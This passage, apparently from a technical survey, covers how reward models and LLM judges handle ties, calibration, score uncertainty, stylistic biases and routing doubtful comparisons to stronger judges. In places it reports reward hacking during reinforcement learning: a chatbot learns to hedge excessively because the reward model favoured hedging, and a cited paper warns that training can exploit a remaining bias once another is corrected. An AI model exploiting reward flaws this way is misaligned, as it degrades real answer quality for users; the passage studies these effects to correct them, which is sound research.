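A model with low specificity is called oversensitive. The Wimbledon example has six right answers and two wrong ones, which form 12 pairs of unequal quality and 16 pairs of equal quality. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 separates 10 of the 12 unequal pairs, for a discriminative ability of 83%, and fails only on the two that include Farah. It treats 4 of the 16 equal pairs as ties, for a specificity of 25%. ArmoRM scores the same answers between 0.031 and 0.084. With a tolerance of 0.008, it separates 7 of the 12 unequal pairs and treats 3 of the 16 equal pairs as ties.

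If tied pairs count towards accuracy, accuracy is a weighted average of discriminative ability and specificity at zero tolerance. A continuous scorer almost never gives two answers the same score, so its specificity at zero tolerance is about zero. If half the pairs in a test were tied, a reward model that ranked all the others correctly would have an accuracy of only about 50%.

### The limit on any tolerance

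A wider tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, no tolerance brings the average of these two measures above 5/6. In this model, answers are either right or wrong, right answers score one unit higher on average, and each score includes an error drawn uniformly from between −½ and ½. The errors are too small for a wrong answer to outscore a right one.

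The difference between two such errors lies between −1 and 1, and small differences are the most likely. When two answers are equally good, this difference is the whole margin, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is (1 − ε)². When one answer is right and the other wrong, the margin is 1 plus the difference, and the chance that it is ε or less is ε²/2. Therefore

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2,

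specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε²,

average = ½ + ε − ¾ε².

The slope of the average is 1 − (3/2)ε, which reaches zero at ε = 2/3. The average there is ½ + 2/3 − 1/3 = 5/6.

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Tolerances have this limit because they depend only on the distance between two scores. Suppose wrong answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and right answers between 0.5 and 1.5. Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are close together, but one belongs to a wrong answer and the other to a right one, while scores of 0.55 and 1.45 are far apart and both belong to right answers. A cutoff at 0.5 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, so replacing each score below it with 0 and each score above it with 1 raises both measures to 100%. The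 cutoff is hard to find because it can differ for every prompt, and two scores are not enough to locate it.

The 5/6 figure applies only to two levels of quality. If half of the unequal pairs were two levels apart, the best tolerance would reach an average of 0.9. With normally distributed errors, right and wrong answers overlap, so no cut separates them perfectly. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a cut halfway between the levels still has a higher average than any tolerance smaller than the distance between them, although the advantage can be close to zero.

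However, the average may be the wrong target for a system that abstains on ties. The table below assumes normal errors, levels two standard deviations apart, and a tolerance at which both methods leave the same share of unequal pairs undecided.

| Method | Unequal pairs ranked correctly | Undecided | Ranked wrongly | Equal pairs recognised as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |
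| Tolerance of 0.59 | 72.1% | 26.7% | 1.2% | 59% |
| Cut halfway between levels | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 73% |

The cut identifies more of the equal pairs but makes twice as many wrong choices as the tolerance. An agent that only needs to avoid bad choices is better off with a threshold on the margin. The cut is more useful when treating equal answers as different does harm, as it can in training.

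### Grouping answers by score

In practice nobody knows the quality levels in advance. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by grouping answers whose scores are probably close:

1. The reward model scores a batch of answers to the same prompt.
2. It scores each answer four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network on each pass. The standard deviation of an answer's scores, σ, is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about it.
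3. For every pair of answers with margin m, the method calculates the chance that the true scores are less than Δ apart. It treats the errors as normal and independent, so this chance is Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where s = √(σ_A² + σ_B²).
4. The method merges answers into groups, starting with the closest, as long as this chance stays above a minimum for every pair within a group.
5. Each group receives a whole number according to the rank of its average score, and all the answers in the group get that number as their reward.

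For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the minimum chance is 80%. The team chose these values using 13 handwritten prompts. A margin of 10 would imply a 99.995% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the method can overrule preferences that look certain.

Suppose every Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 apart and have an 86% chance of being within 10 of each other, so they can share a group. Djokovic and Cabal are 14.1 apart and have only a 7% chance. The method puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis in another. Sock no longer outranks Farah, but two correct answers now have the same reward as two wrong ones.

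On the Ties subset, the team counted margins of up to about a tenth of the prompt's score range as ties. Each cell below gives the result in percent before and after grouping, except for the Ties score.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
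| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Grouping raised the average for all four models but lowered their official Ties scores. The official rule is much stricter about mixing right and wrong answers, since a single right answer in the same group as a wrong one fails the whole prompt for accuracy. A weakness of the new measures is that they treat all wrong answers as equally bad, so a model loses specificity for scoring "pink" above "Tuesday" as a colour of the rainbow.

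Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate test of how many dropout passes to use, Skywork V1 with the standard four passes averaged 70.9, almost the same as without grouping. GRM with grouping passed the margin test on 59.8% of prompts but the accuracy test on only 35.3%. This is impossible under the rule as stated, because a model that fails for accuracy has no positive gap between right and wrong answers. The calculation may have counted a gap of zero as a pass when the spread was also zero, which would give a model credit for putting right and wrong answers in the same group.

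### Effects on reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning method in these experiments compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. A difference in reward between two equally good responses therefore pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring one.

To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of preferences. In 80% of the pairs, only the preferred response followed the user's instructions. In the other 20%, the responses were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A chatbot trained on the original scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. It eventually answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly". With grouped scores, the chatbot hedged less and kept its gains in following instructions. When hedging pairs made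 up 10% of the data, the original scores did less damage.

The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four existing reward models, at two strengths of penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, and ran each combination three times. They tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, which gave 24 comparisons. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the team classed the other 14 as no significant change.

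With the weaker penalty, grouping raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 39.5 to 45.9 with GRM and from 19.1 to 38.0 with ArmoRM. The chatbot had scored 47.2 before this training, so grouping reduced the loss in these cases but did not produce a gain. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three grouped runs went badly wrong. The standard deviation was 28.3, so the drop was not significant. Three runs are too few to rule out that grouping sometimes makes training less stable.

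### Training with tie labels

Reward models might treat equal answers better if their training data included ties. Most preference datasets force people to choose, even between answers they consider tied. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the effect when people make those choices at random. If the Rao-Kupper model describes people's judgements, a plain Bradley-Terry model learns margins that are too narrow. With the earlier setting, where equal answers tie half the time, a true margin of 0.1 shrinks to 0.075 and a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.77. Discarding the ties instead makes the margins too wide. Two reward models can therefore need different thresholds only because their annotators had different instructions about ties.

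Liu and colleagues propose a way to correct the shrinkage without tie labels. They tested it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a very small language model, the correction raised accuracy on unseen preferences from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected version won 54% to 56% of the comparisons that had a winner, according to two LLM judges.

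For their experiment with tie labels, they simulated the ties because they had no suitable human data. They asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's comparisons were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2.2%. Because the two counts differ fourfold, the labels are an unreliable guide to which answers people would call tied. The data was also likely to contain few ties, because Bai and colleagues had discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

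The team then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without the tie labels, using one language model as the labeller and the other as the judge. The version with tie labels won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose. With Llama's labels, it won more than half the time when ties made up more than a fifth of the data. Results with Qwen's labels were slightly weaker. These mixtures contain far more ties than the original data, and both the tie labels and the verdicts came from language models rather than people.

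Small margins would have been a poor substitute for tie labels. Liu and colleagues give examples from Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. When a user asked for help with a running routine, one response asked what kind of running they were interested in and the other asked what kind of program they wanted. The average margin was 0.003, and the responses seem equally good. The average margin was zero for two responses about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, but one listed several themes while the other rambled about homelessness and having children, and many readers would prefer the list.

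### Training with graded preferences

In the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, people graded their preferences on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of possible margins into bands, one for each level, with the middle band for answers that are about equal. Training adjusts the scores and the boundaries together, whereas Meta's developers had to choose their added terms by hand. With only three levels (worse, equal and better), the symmetric version of this model is the same as Rao-Kupper, and the upper boundary of the middle band is the tie parameter α.

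Its symmetric version had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons with other ways of using graded preferences, across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. On RewardBench, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. The average margin on its errors was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. Its largest margin on an error was below 2.5, while the plain model's were as high as 20.

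A deferral rule needs errors to have narrow margins, but the drop in error margins is limited evidence of improvement because it partly reflects the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large boundaries during training to keep them from growing without limit, which also holds down that scale. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would shrink its average error margin just as much without improving its discrimination. A fair test would compare the margins on errors with the margins on correct choices from the same model. The drop in the number of errors, however, doesn't depend on scale.

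Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether a developer could add the bands after training. They fitted boundaries to the margins of three finished reward models, then used each to predict the level people chose in 448 unseen comparisons from HelpSteer2.

| Reward model | Exact level | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, bands added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
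| Meta's added terms, bands added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, bands added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Scores and bands trained together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Picking one of the seven levels at random would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the margins of the finished models carried little usable information about strength of preference. Training everything together helped considerably, but the model still chose the exact level in only 30% of comparisons. These results average over all seven levels, so they don't show how often the model correctly rated pairs that people had called equal.

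### Continuous scores and whole-number ratings

A reward model with continuous scores almost never returns an exact tie, but judges that rate answers in whole numbers often do. Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate four candidate answers from 1 to 10, and the judges tended to give several of them the same rating. Kwok and colleagues measured a tie rate of 27% for a judge comparing attempts at terminal tasks.

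Rounding alone can produce many of these ties. Suppose a judge scores each answer precisely, then rounds the score to the nearest whole number. Two answers that are 0.2 apart will get the same rating about 80% of the time, and two that are 0.8 apart will tie about 20% of the time. Ties are more common among close answers, so they are a reasonable but noisy signal for deferring. Rounding will sometimes separate answers the judge barely distinguishes and sometimes tie answers it would otherwise rank with more confidence.

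A scorer's tie rate alone is a poor measure of its quality. The table below describes five invented scorers, each with a tolerance of zero, on 100 pairs of answers. The two answers are equally good in 40 pairs and differ in quality in the other 60.

| Scorer | Tie rate | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, ranks every unequal pair correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, assigns scores at random | 0% | 50% | 0% |
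| Whole numbers, ties on exactly the 40 equal pairs | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers, ties on 40 of the unequal pairs and gets the other 20 right | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| Gives every answer a 7 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models and LLM judges could pick the better of two research ideas, as determined by evidence such as whether a conference had accepted the paper. Skywork V2 and ArmoRM give continuous scores and so picked a winner in every pair, but on the pairs based on peer review they were right only 50.4% and 48.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The best LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 62.8%. A Bradley-Terry reward model that the team trained on research ideas reached 67.8%, and it also gives continuous scores, so those were not the obstacle.

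Xin and colleagues give half credit for a tie. This is fair to judges that rate in whole numbers, but it hides how often they tie. GPT-5.5 scored 58.0% as a judge on the same pairs. A judge could get that score by deciding every pair and getting 42% wrong. It could also tie on 40% of pairs, get 38% right and get 22% wrong, in which case 37% of its decisions would be wrong. An engineer who wants to defer on ties would need the tie rate and the error rate separately.

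## Experiments comparing ways to calibrate scorers

An engineer with a few hundred labelled comparisons can make a scorer's probabilities more accurate without retraining it. The usual methods fit a curve that converts the size of each margin, m, into the chance that the higher-scored answer is right. Temperature scaling divides every margin by a single number T, while Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b:

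Temperature: P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)),

Platt: P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·m + b))).

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes the best values as those that minimise log loss on held-out data. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits a step function that never falls as the margin widens.

The table below fits all three to the invented reward model with inflated scores, whose margins were 1, 10 and 30.

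| Margin | Right | Original formula | Temperature (T = 13.1) | Platt (a = 0.069, b = 0.14) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 of 40 | 0.731 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 21 of 30 | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| 30 | 27 of 30 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.900 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 0.19 to 0.02, and Platt scaling lowers it to 0.002. Isotonic regression matches the observed accuracies exactly, because they already rise with the margin. When accuracy falls as the margin grows, isotonic regression averages neighbouring cases until the decrease disappears. For example, if a scorer makes six comparisons with margins of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0, and gets only those at 0.4 and 1.5 wrong, isotonic regression assigns 50% to the four smallest margins and 100% to the two largest. Two correct answers are too few to justify 100%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide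 to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression needs more labels than Platt scaling to avoid this kind of overfitting.

Simple calibration fits tend to stay accurate on new data of the same kind. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports this for Platt scaling on language tasks, using models' own confidence instead of reward margins. WildReward's low ECE is another example. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) describes a stricter test for reward scorers, in which each scorer's temperature is chosen on 11,026 pairs and evaluated on 11,535 pairs from other prompts.

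In practice, the data often changes in ways these tests don't cover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that no single calibration curve suits every type of prompt, and that a curve fitted to an earlier version of a chatbot becomes unreliable as reinforcement learning changes the scores.

### Why rescaling cannot repair discrimination

All three methods give a wider margin a probability at least as high as a narrower one, provided the slope in Platt scaling is positive. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, which changes how extreme the probabilities are but preserves their ranking. A system that can defer 40 of 100 comparisons will therefore defer the same 40 before and after rescaling.

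Rescaling does change the effect of a threshold stated as a probability. With a threshold of 0.8, the inflated model decides 60 comparisons before temperature scaling and gets 20% of them wrong. After scaling, it decides 30 and gets 10% wrong. An engineer could have got the same result by setting the margin threshold at 20.

Isotonic regression can lose information because it gives every margin on the same step the same probability. If accuracy falls as margins widen, as in the earlier example of a model whose scores are influenced by style, the fitted function is a single flat step, and no threshold on the calibrated probability can separate the cases.

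To change which pairs look least certain, a method needs information besides the margin, such as the type of prompt. Fitting code and poetry separately would correct the earlier reward model that was equally confident about both. But this requires labels for each type, and 100 labels on a type with 70% accuracy still leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### Keeping weak judges

Other judges' votes also provide information, even if those judges are less accurate. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and all three make errors independently. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each by the log odds that the judge is right, which is 2.20 for the good judge and 0.85 for each weak one. Even together, the weak judges can't outvote the good one, but their disagreement is evidence that it is wrong.

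| Weak judges' votes | Share of comparisons | Good judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the good judge | 45% | 98% |
| One agrees | 42% | 90% |
| Neither agrees | 13% | 62% |

Deferring the 13% of comparisons in the last row lowers the error rate from 10% on all comparisons to 5.9% on the rest. A judge who is right 30% of the time would be as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because the system can reverse the first judge's votes.

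*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether it is better to keep every judge or only the most accurate ones. Panels of 38 to 174 reward models and LLM judges voted on pairs from four benchmarks with known answers. Li used half of the labelled pairs to set the judges' weights and fit a calibration curve, and the other half to test the result. The signal was a weighted vote, not a reward margin. The curve was a beta calibration, which resembles Platt scaling but has separate slopes for probabilities near 0 and near 1.

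Before calibration, smaller panels did better. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges were right on 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for all 38 judges. Judges with similar training make similar mistakes, so treating their votes as independent makes the full panel overconfident. After calibration, the full panels had lower log loss in nearly every comparison. On RewardBench 2, for example, the loss was 0.006 with all 174 reward models and 0.013 with the best five.

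The calibrated results look implausibly good. On JudgeBench, beta calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, although its only input was the panel's combined score and it barely changed the order of the pairs. Nearly all the calibrated probabilities were above 0.8. Isotonic regression reached a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest possible when probabilities are capped at 0.999. These results may have arisen because the right answer had the same code in every pair, so the curve could learn to return almost 1 for any combined score. That seems likelier than Li's explanation, overfitting, which should raise the loss on held-out pairs.

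If so, the experiment doesn't establish how much weak judges help, and its finding that about 30 labels are enough for beta calibration is equally doubtful. The mathematical argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on the experiment. Li proves that adding judges can't raise the lowest achievable log loss, but reaching that minimum requires labels to learn how the judges' errors are related.

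### Changing how the scorer trains

Other methods use strength of preference in training. Ordinal regression, the method with learned bands described earlier, centres a logistic curve on the margin. The probability of each level of preference is the area under the curve between that level's two boundaries. With boundaries at 0.5 and 2, a margin of 1 gives "slightly better" a 35% chance and "significantly better" a 27% chance. The method needs graded labels. Afsharrad and colleagues report that about 85% of predictions on held-out data were within one level of people's choices, a higher share than in their HelpSteer2 comparison.

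An adaptive margin avoids the need for graded labels. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their model keeps its ability to generate text, so it can also calculate how likely it would have been to write each answer. The required lead for the chosen answer is

M = log P(chosen answer) − log P(rejected answer),

and the training loss is −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − M), where σ is the logistic function. The chosen answer needs a wider lead when the model itself would have been more likely to write it.

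Fang and colleagues' reward model did 13% better on preference ranking than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They started with 4,600 expert-labelled pairs for how attractive the character was and 4,873 for consistency with the character's background, then added pairs from an unlabelled pool of 20,000. They kept a pair if its score margin plus M exceeded a threshold, and had language models rewrite the weaker answers in low-scoring pairs. Filtering by the model's own confidence reduces the need for labels, but it can add confident mistakes to the training data.

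The loss makes the final margins hard to interpret. If M is treated as fixed and a share p of people prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when

margin = log(p / (1 − p)) + log P(A) − log P(B).

Suppose 60% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a calibrated margin of 0.41. If A's log probability is 2 higher than B's, the best margin is 2.41, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 92%. If it is 2 lower, the best margin is −1.59 and the model ranks B first. Near ties are the easiest pairs to reverse. An engineer who wants a probability should subtract the difference in log probabilities from the margin before fitting a curve. Length can also matter, because a longer answer will usually have a lower log probability if the log probabilities are summed over words.

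### Estimating uncertainty in the scores

A small margin is more worrying when the scores behind it are unreliable. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that estimate this reliability by producing many plausible scores for the same answer and measuring their spread.

| Method | Source of the different scores | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of output heads | 20 small networks with different starting weights | Only the small networks |
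| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of added weights | Added weights throughout the model |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns of switched-off units before the output layer | The whole language model |
| Bayesian output layer | A probability distribution over the last layer's weights | Only the last layer |

All four learn from ordinary preference pairs alone. Two networks in an ensemble could produce the same margins while their scores drift far apart, because the training loss constrains only the margins. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises scores for moving away from zero, which stops the drift from inflating the spread.

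The Bayesian output layer has an exact formula. If z is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent an answer, then

score uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ d·dᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, d is the difference between a pair's two representations, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the layer's uncertainty before training. Suppose the representation has one number for code quality and one for verse quality. If λ is 1 and the training data consists of 99 pairs that differ by 1 in code quality and not at all in verse quality, the uncertainty is 0.1 per unit of code quality and 1 per unit of verse quality. The uncertainty therefore shows that the training data had no information about verse quality, which the margin alone can't show.

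*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each score and counts a ranking as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. For the goldfish poems with scores of 2.3 and 2.2, intervals of ±0.6 overlap heavily, and the chance that people prefer the first poem could be anywhere from 25% to 79%. Intervals of ±0.04 don't overlap, so the ranking counts as confident, but the chance is still only 50.5% to 54.5%. A confident ranking therefore doesn't imply that deferral is unnecessary or that many people would notice the difference.

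Separate intervals for the two scores can also exaggerate the uncertainty about which answer is better. If three networks score one poem 1, 2 and 3, and the other 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8, the intervals overlap although every network scores the first poem 0.2 higher. For deferral, it makes more sense to measure the spread of the networks' margins, because errors that affect both scores equally then cancel.

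The researchers trained scorers on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, using a score that rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian output layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects, though the gains from size shrank as models grew. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen3 model. The starting model mattered less for methods that adjust the whole model.

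The Skywork models had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so their advantage may come mostly from having far more training data. *RewardUQ* compares these methods with one another but not with a plain threshold on the margin, so it doesn't show how much the extra computation would improve deferral.

### Matching the share of people

Reward models in an ensemble can also disagree because people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models so that the weighted share of models preferring response A to response B matches the share of people who do. The paper calls such a set pairwise calibrated. If 70% of people prefer a rhyming goldfish poem to the alternative, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too.

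Such a set can represent preferences that a single score can't. In Xing's example, the best-fitting single scores put B slightly ahead of A, although 60% of people prefer A. A set reproduces all the vote shares in that example if it gives a weight of 48% to the order A > B > C, 12% to A > C > B and 40% to B > C > A.

A small set of models can be enough. If a set copied the preferences of k people drawn at random, the average squared gap between its share and the true share p would be p(1 − p)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 for 25 models. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even with exact vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train each new model on the gap between people's votes and the current set's prediction, then adjust all the weights.

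This training needs several opinions on every pair. Three of the four datasets averaged 3.5 to 7.6 human annotators per pair, and the fourth used ten model-based scores instead. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than the best possible single model that always picks the majority's choice, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

The single model in that comparison could predict only 0% or 100%, so its squared error is at least 0.09 when opinion is split 70 to 30. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.85 would predict 70% and have no error. The experiment therefore shows that a set can represent disagreement, but not that it does so better than a calibrated margin.

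Disagreement among scorers is meant to indicate a lack of training data in the ensembles that *RewardUQ* tests, but in a pairwise calibrated set it indicates that annotators' votes were divided. Votes can also be divided when annotators choose at random between equally good answers.

### Biases that average calibration can hide

A reward model can be well calibrated overall and still reward features that don't make an answer better. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.5 to a score without improving the answer, and that the margins would otherwise be calibrated. At a margin of 1.39, the formula gives an 80% chance that the higher-scored answer is right. The true chance is 71% if that answer is the confident-sounding one and 87% if it is the hesitant one. If the two cases are equally common, a curve fitted to margins alone gives both about 79%. A system that defers below 75% would then accept the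 confident-sounding answer when it should have deferred.

When the confident-sounding answer scores 0.1 higher, it has only a 40% chance of being right, so the bias has reversed the ranking. Li describes a version of Platt scaling that uses features of each comparison as well as the score. If tone were one of those features, the fitted curve could correct for it, given enough labelled examples of each case.

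*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this bias by adding confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, reward models consistently preferred the copy rated 7 to 10 over the copy rated 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews related work in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with hedging words.

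Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on good answers and low ones on bad answers. They took the answers from existing preference pairs with clear differences in quality and assigned the ratings at random, so they needed no new human labels. On grade-school mathematics problems, a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model had an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained normally. This ECE measures the calibration of the chatbot's stated confidence, not of the reward margins.

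Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including three from the Skywork V2 family. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When the right answer had this opening, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hesitant wrong one.

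The effect of length has become less predictable. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to mathematics problems with short versions of the right answer (171 words on average) and long ones (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance with the short versions but usually chose the right answer when it was long. A calibration test on the long versions would have made this model look reliable, although it was responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong answer more often when the right one was long, probably because their developers chose training data to discourage wordiness. A fixed penalty for length would make these newer models worse.

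To remove a bias without retraining, Fein and colleagues average the model's internal activations on answers with a feature, such as hedging, and on answers without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and they subtract the part of each new activation that lies along it. The method needs paired examples, which a language model or a template can supply, but no new preference labels. It reduced the length and hedging biases, including on other data, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hesitant answers where they had ranked them wrongly.

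The correction worked less well against a preference for answers that agree with the user or for the writing style of particular language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can lead reinforcement learning to exploit another. It also cites evidence that people miss more factual errors in assertive text. If so, preference labels contain the same bias, and only labels based on checked facts would reveal it.

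## Experiments that pass uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Removing a bias doesn't give a reward model knowledge it lacks. A stronger LLM judge may have that knowledge, but it is slow if it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a small, fast model for most comparisons and sent the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They built the fast model from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on about 6,800 preference pairs. It reads the prompt and both answers together and returns a margin, instead of scoring each answer separately.

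### Routing on unfamiliarity instead of the margin

A small margin may mean that people disagree about the two answers, and a stronger judge can't resolve that kind of uncertainty. A stronger judge can help more with material that the fast model's training data didn't cover, where the margin could be narrow or wide. Xu and colleagues therefore use epistemic uncertainty to decide which comparisons to pass on, which fits the principle from learning to defer that a case should go to whoever is likely to do better on it.

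An ensemble estimates this uncertainty from the spread of its models' scores. But if the models score answers one at a time, the spread can be wide even when they agree on every margin. More training data would not narrow it, because training does not determine the constant c(x) for each prompt. A model that compares two answers directly has no such constant. Measuring the spread of an ensemble's margins would also avoid the problem, but it requires several models, while the method Xu and colleagues chose needs only one.

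That method is a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, which estimates how far a comparison lies from the training data:

1. The language model turns the prompt and both answers into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps to keep distances between these lists meaningful.
2. The Gaussian-process layer converts h into 4,096 features, φ = √(2/4096) · cos(Wh + b), where W and b contain random numbers that never change. Similar comparisons get similar features, and very different ones get nearly unrelated features.
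3. Training finds weights β that turn the features into a raw margin, g = φᵀβ.
4. One more pass through the training data records which features it covered, in the matrix H = 0.001·I + Σ q(1 − q)φφᵀ. H has the same form as in the Bayesian output layer, except that each training pair counts in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for that pair.
5. The uncertainty of a new comparison is u = √(1 + 10·φᵀH⁻¹φ), and its final margin is g/u.

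Suppose a new comparison has the same features as 400 training pairs, and the model gave each of those pairs a probability of 50%. If we ignore all other training data, u is 1.05. With only 40 such pairs, u is 1.41.

Dividing by u narrows the margin on unfamiliar comparisons, but not by much. If the raw margin is 3 and u is 1.45, the final margin is 2.07, which still implies an 89% preference. A system that deferred when the final margin was below 1 would keep this comparison, while one that deferred when u was above 1.40 would send it to the judge.

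The table gives accuracy in percent for different thresholds on u. For the random columns, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of comparisons to the judge but picked them at random.

| Sent to the judge if u is above | RewardBench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
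| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RM-Bench's hard level, where style misleads reward models, accuracy rose from 44.9% with no routing to 65.3% at the lowest threshold. Random routing reached 59.1%, and the judge alone reached 78.9%.

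### Random routing as the baseline

Sending any comparisons to a better judge should raise accuracy, so an improvement over the fast model alone doesn't show that u is a useful signal. If a random share f goes to the judge, the expected accuracy is

(1 − f) × fast model's accuracy + f × judge's accuracy.

For RM-Bench, with 44.1% of comparisons sent to the judge, this gives 0.559 × 68.0 + 0.441 × 88.1 = 76.9%, close to the measured 77.1%. About 9 points of the 13.9-point gain in accuracy came from using the judge at all, and about 5 came from choosing which comparisons to send.

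The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons. Sending it 44.1% of RM-Bench took 3,007 seconds when the comparisons were chosen by uncertainty and 2,615 seconds when the same number were chosen at random. Uncertainty routing still did better in about the same time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

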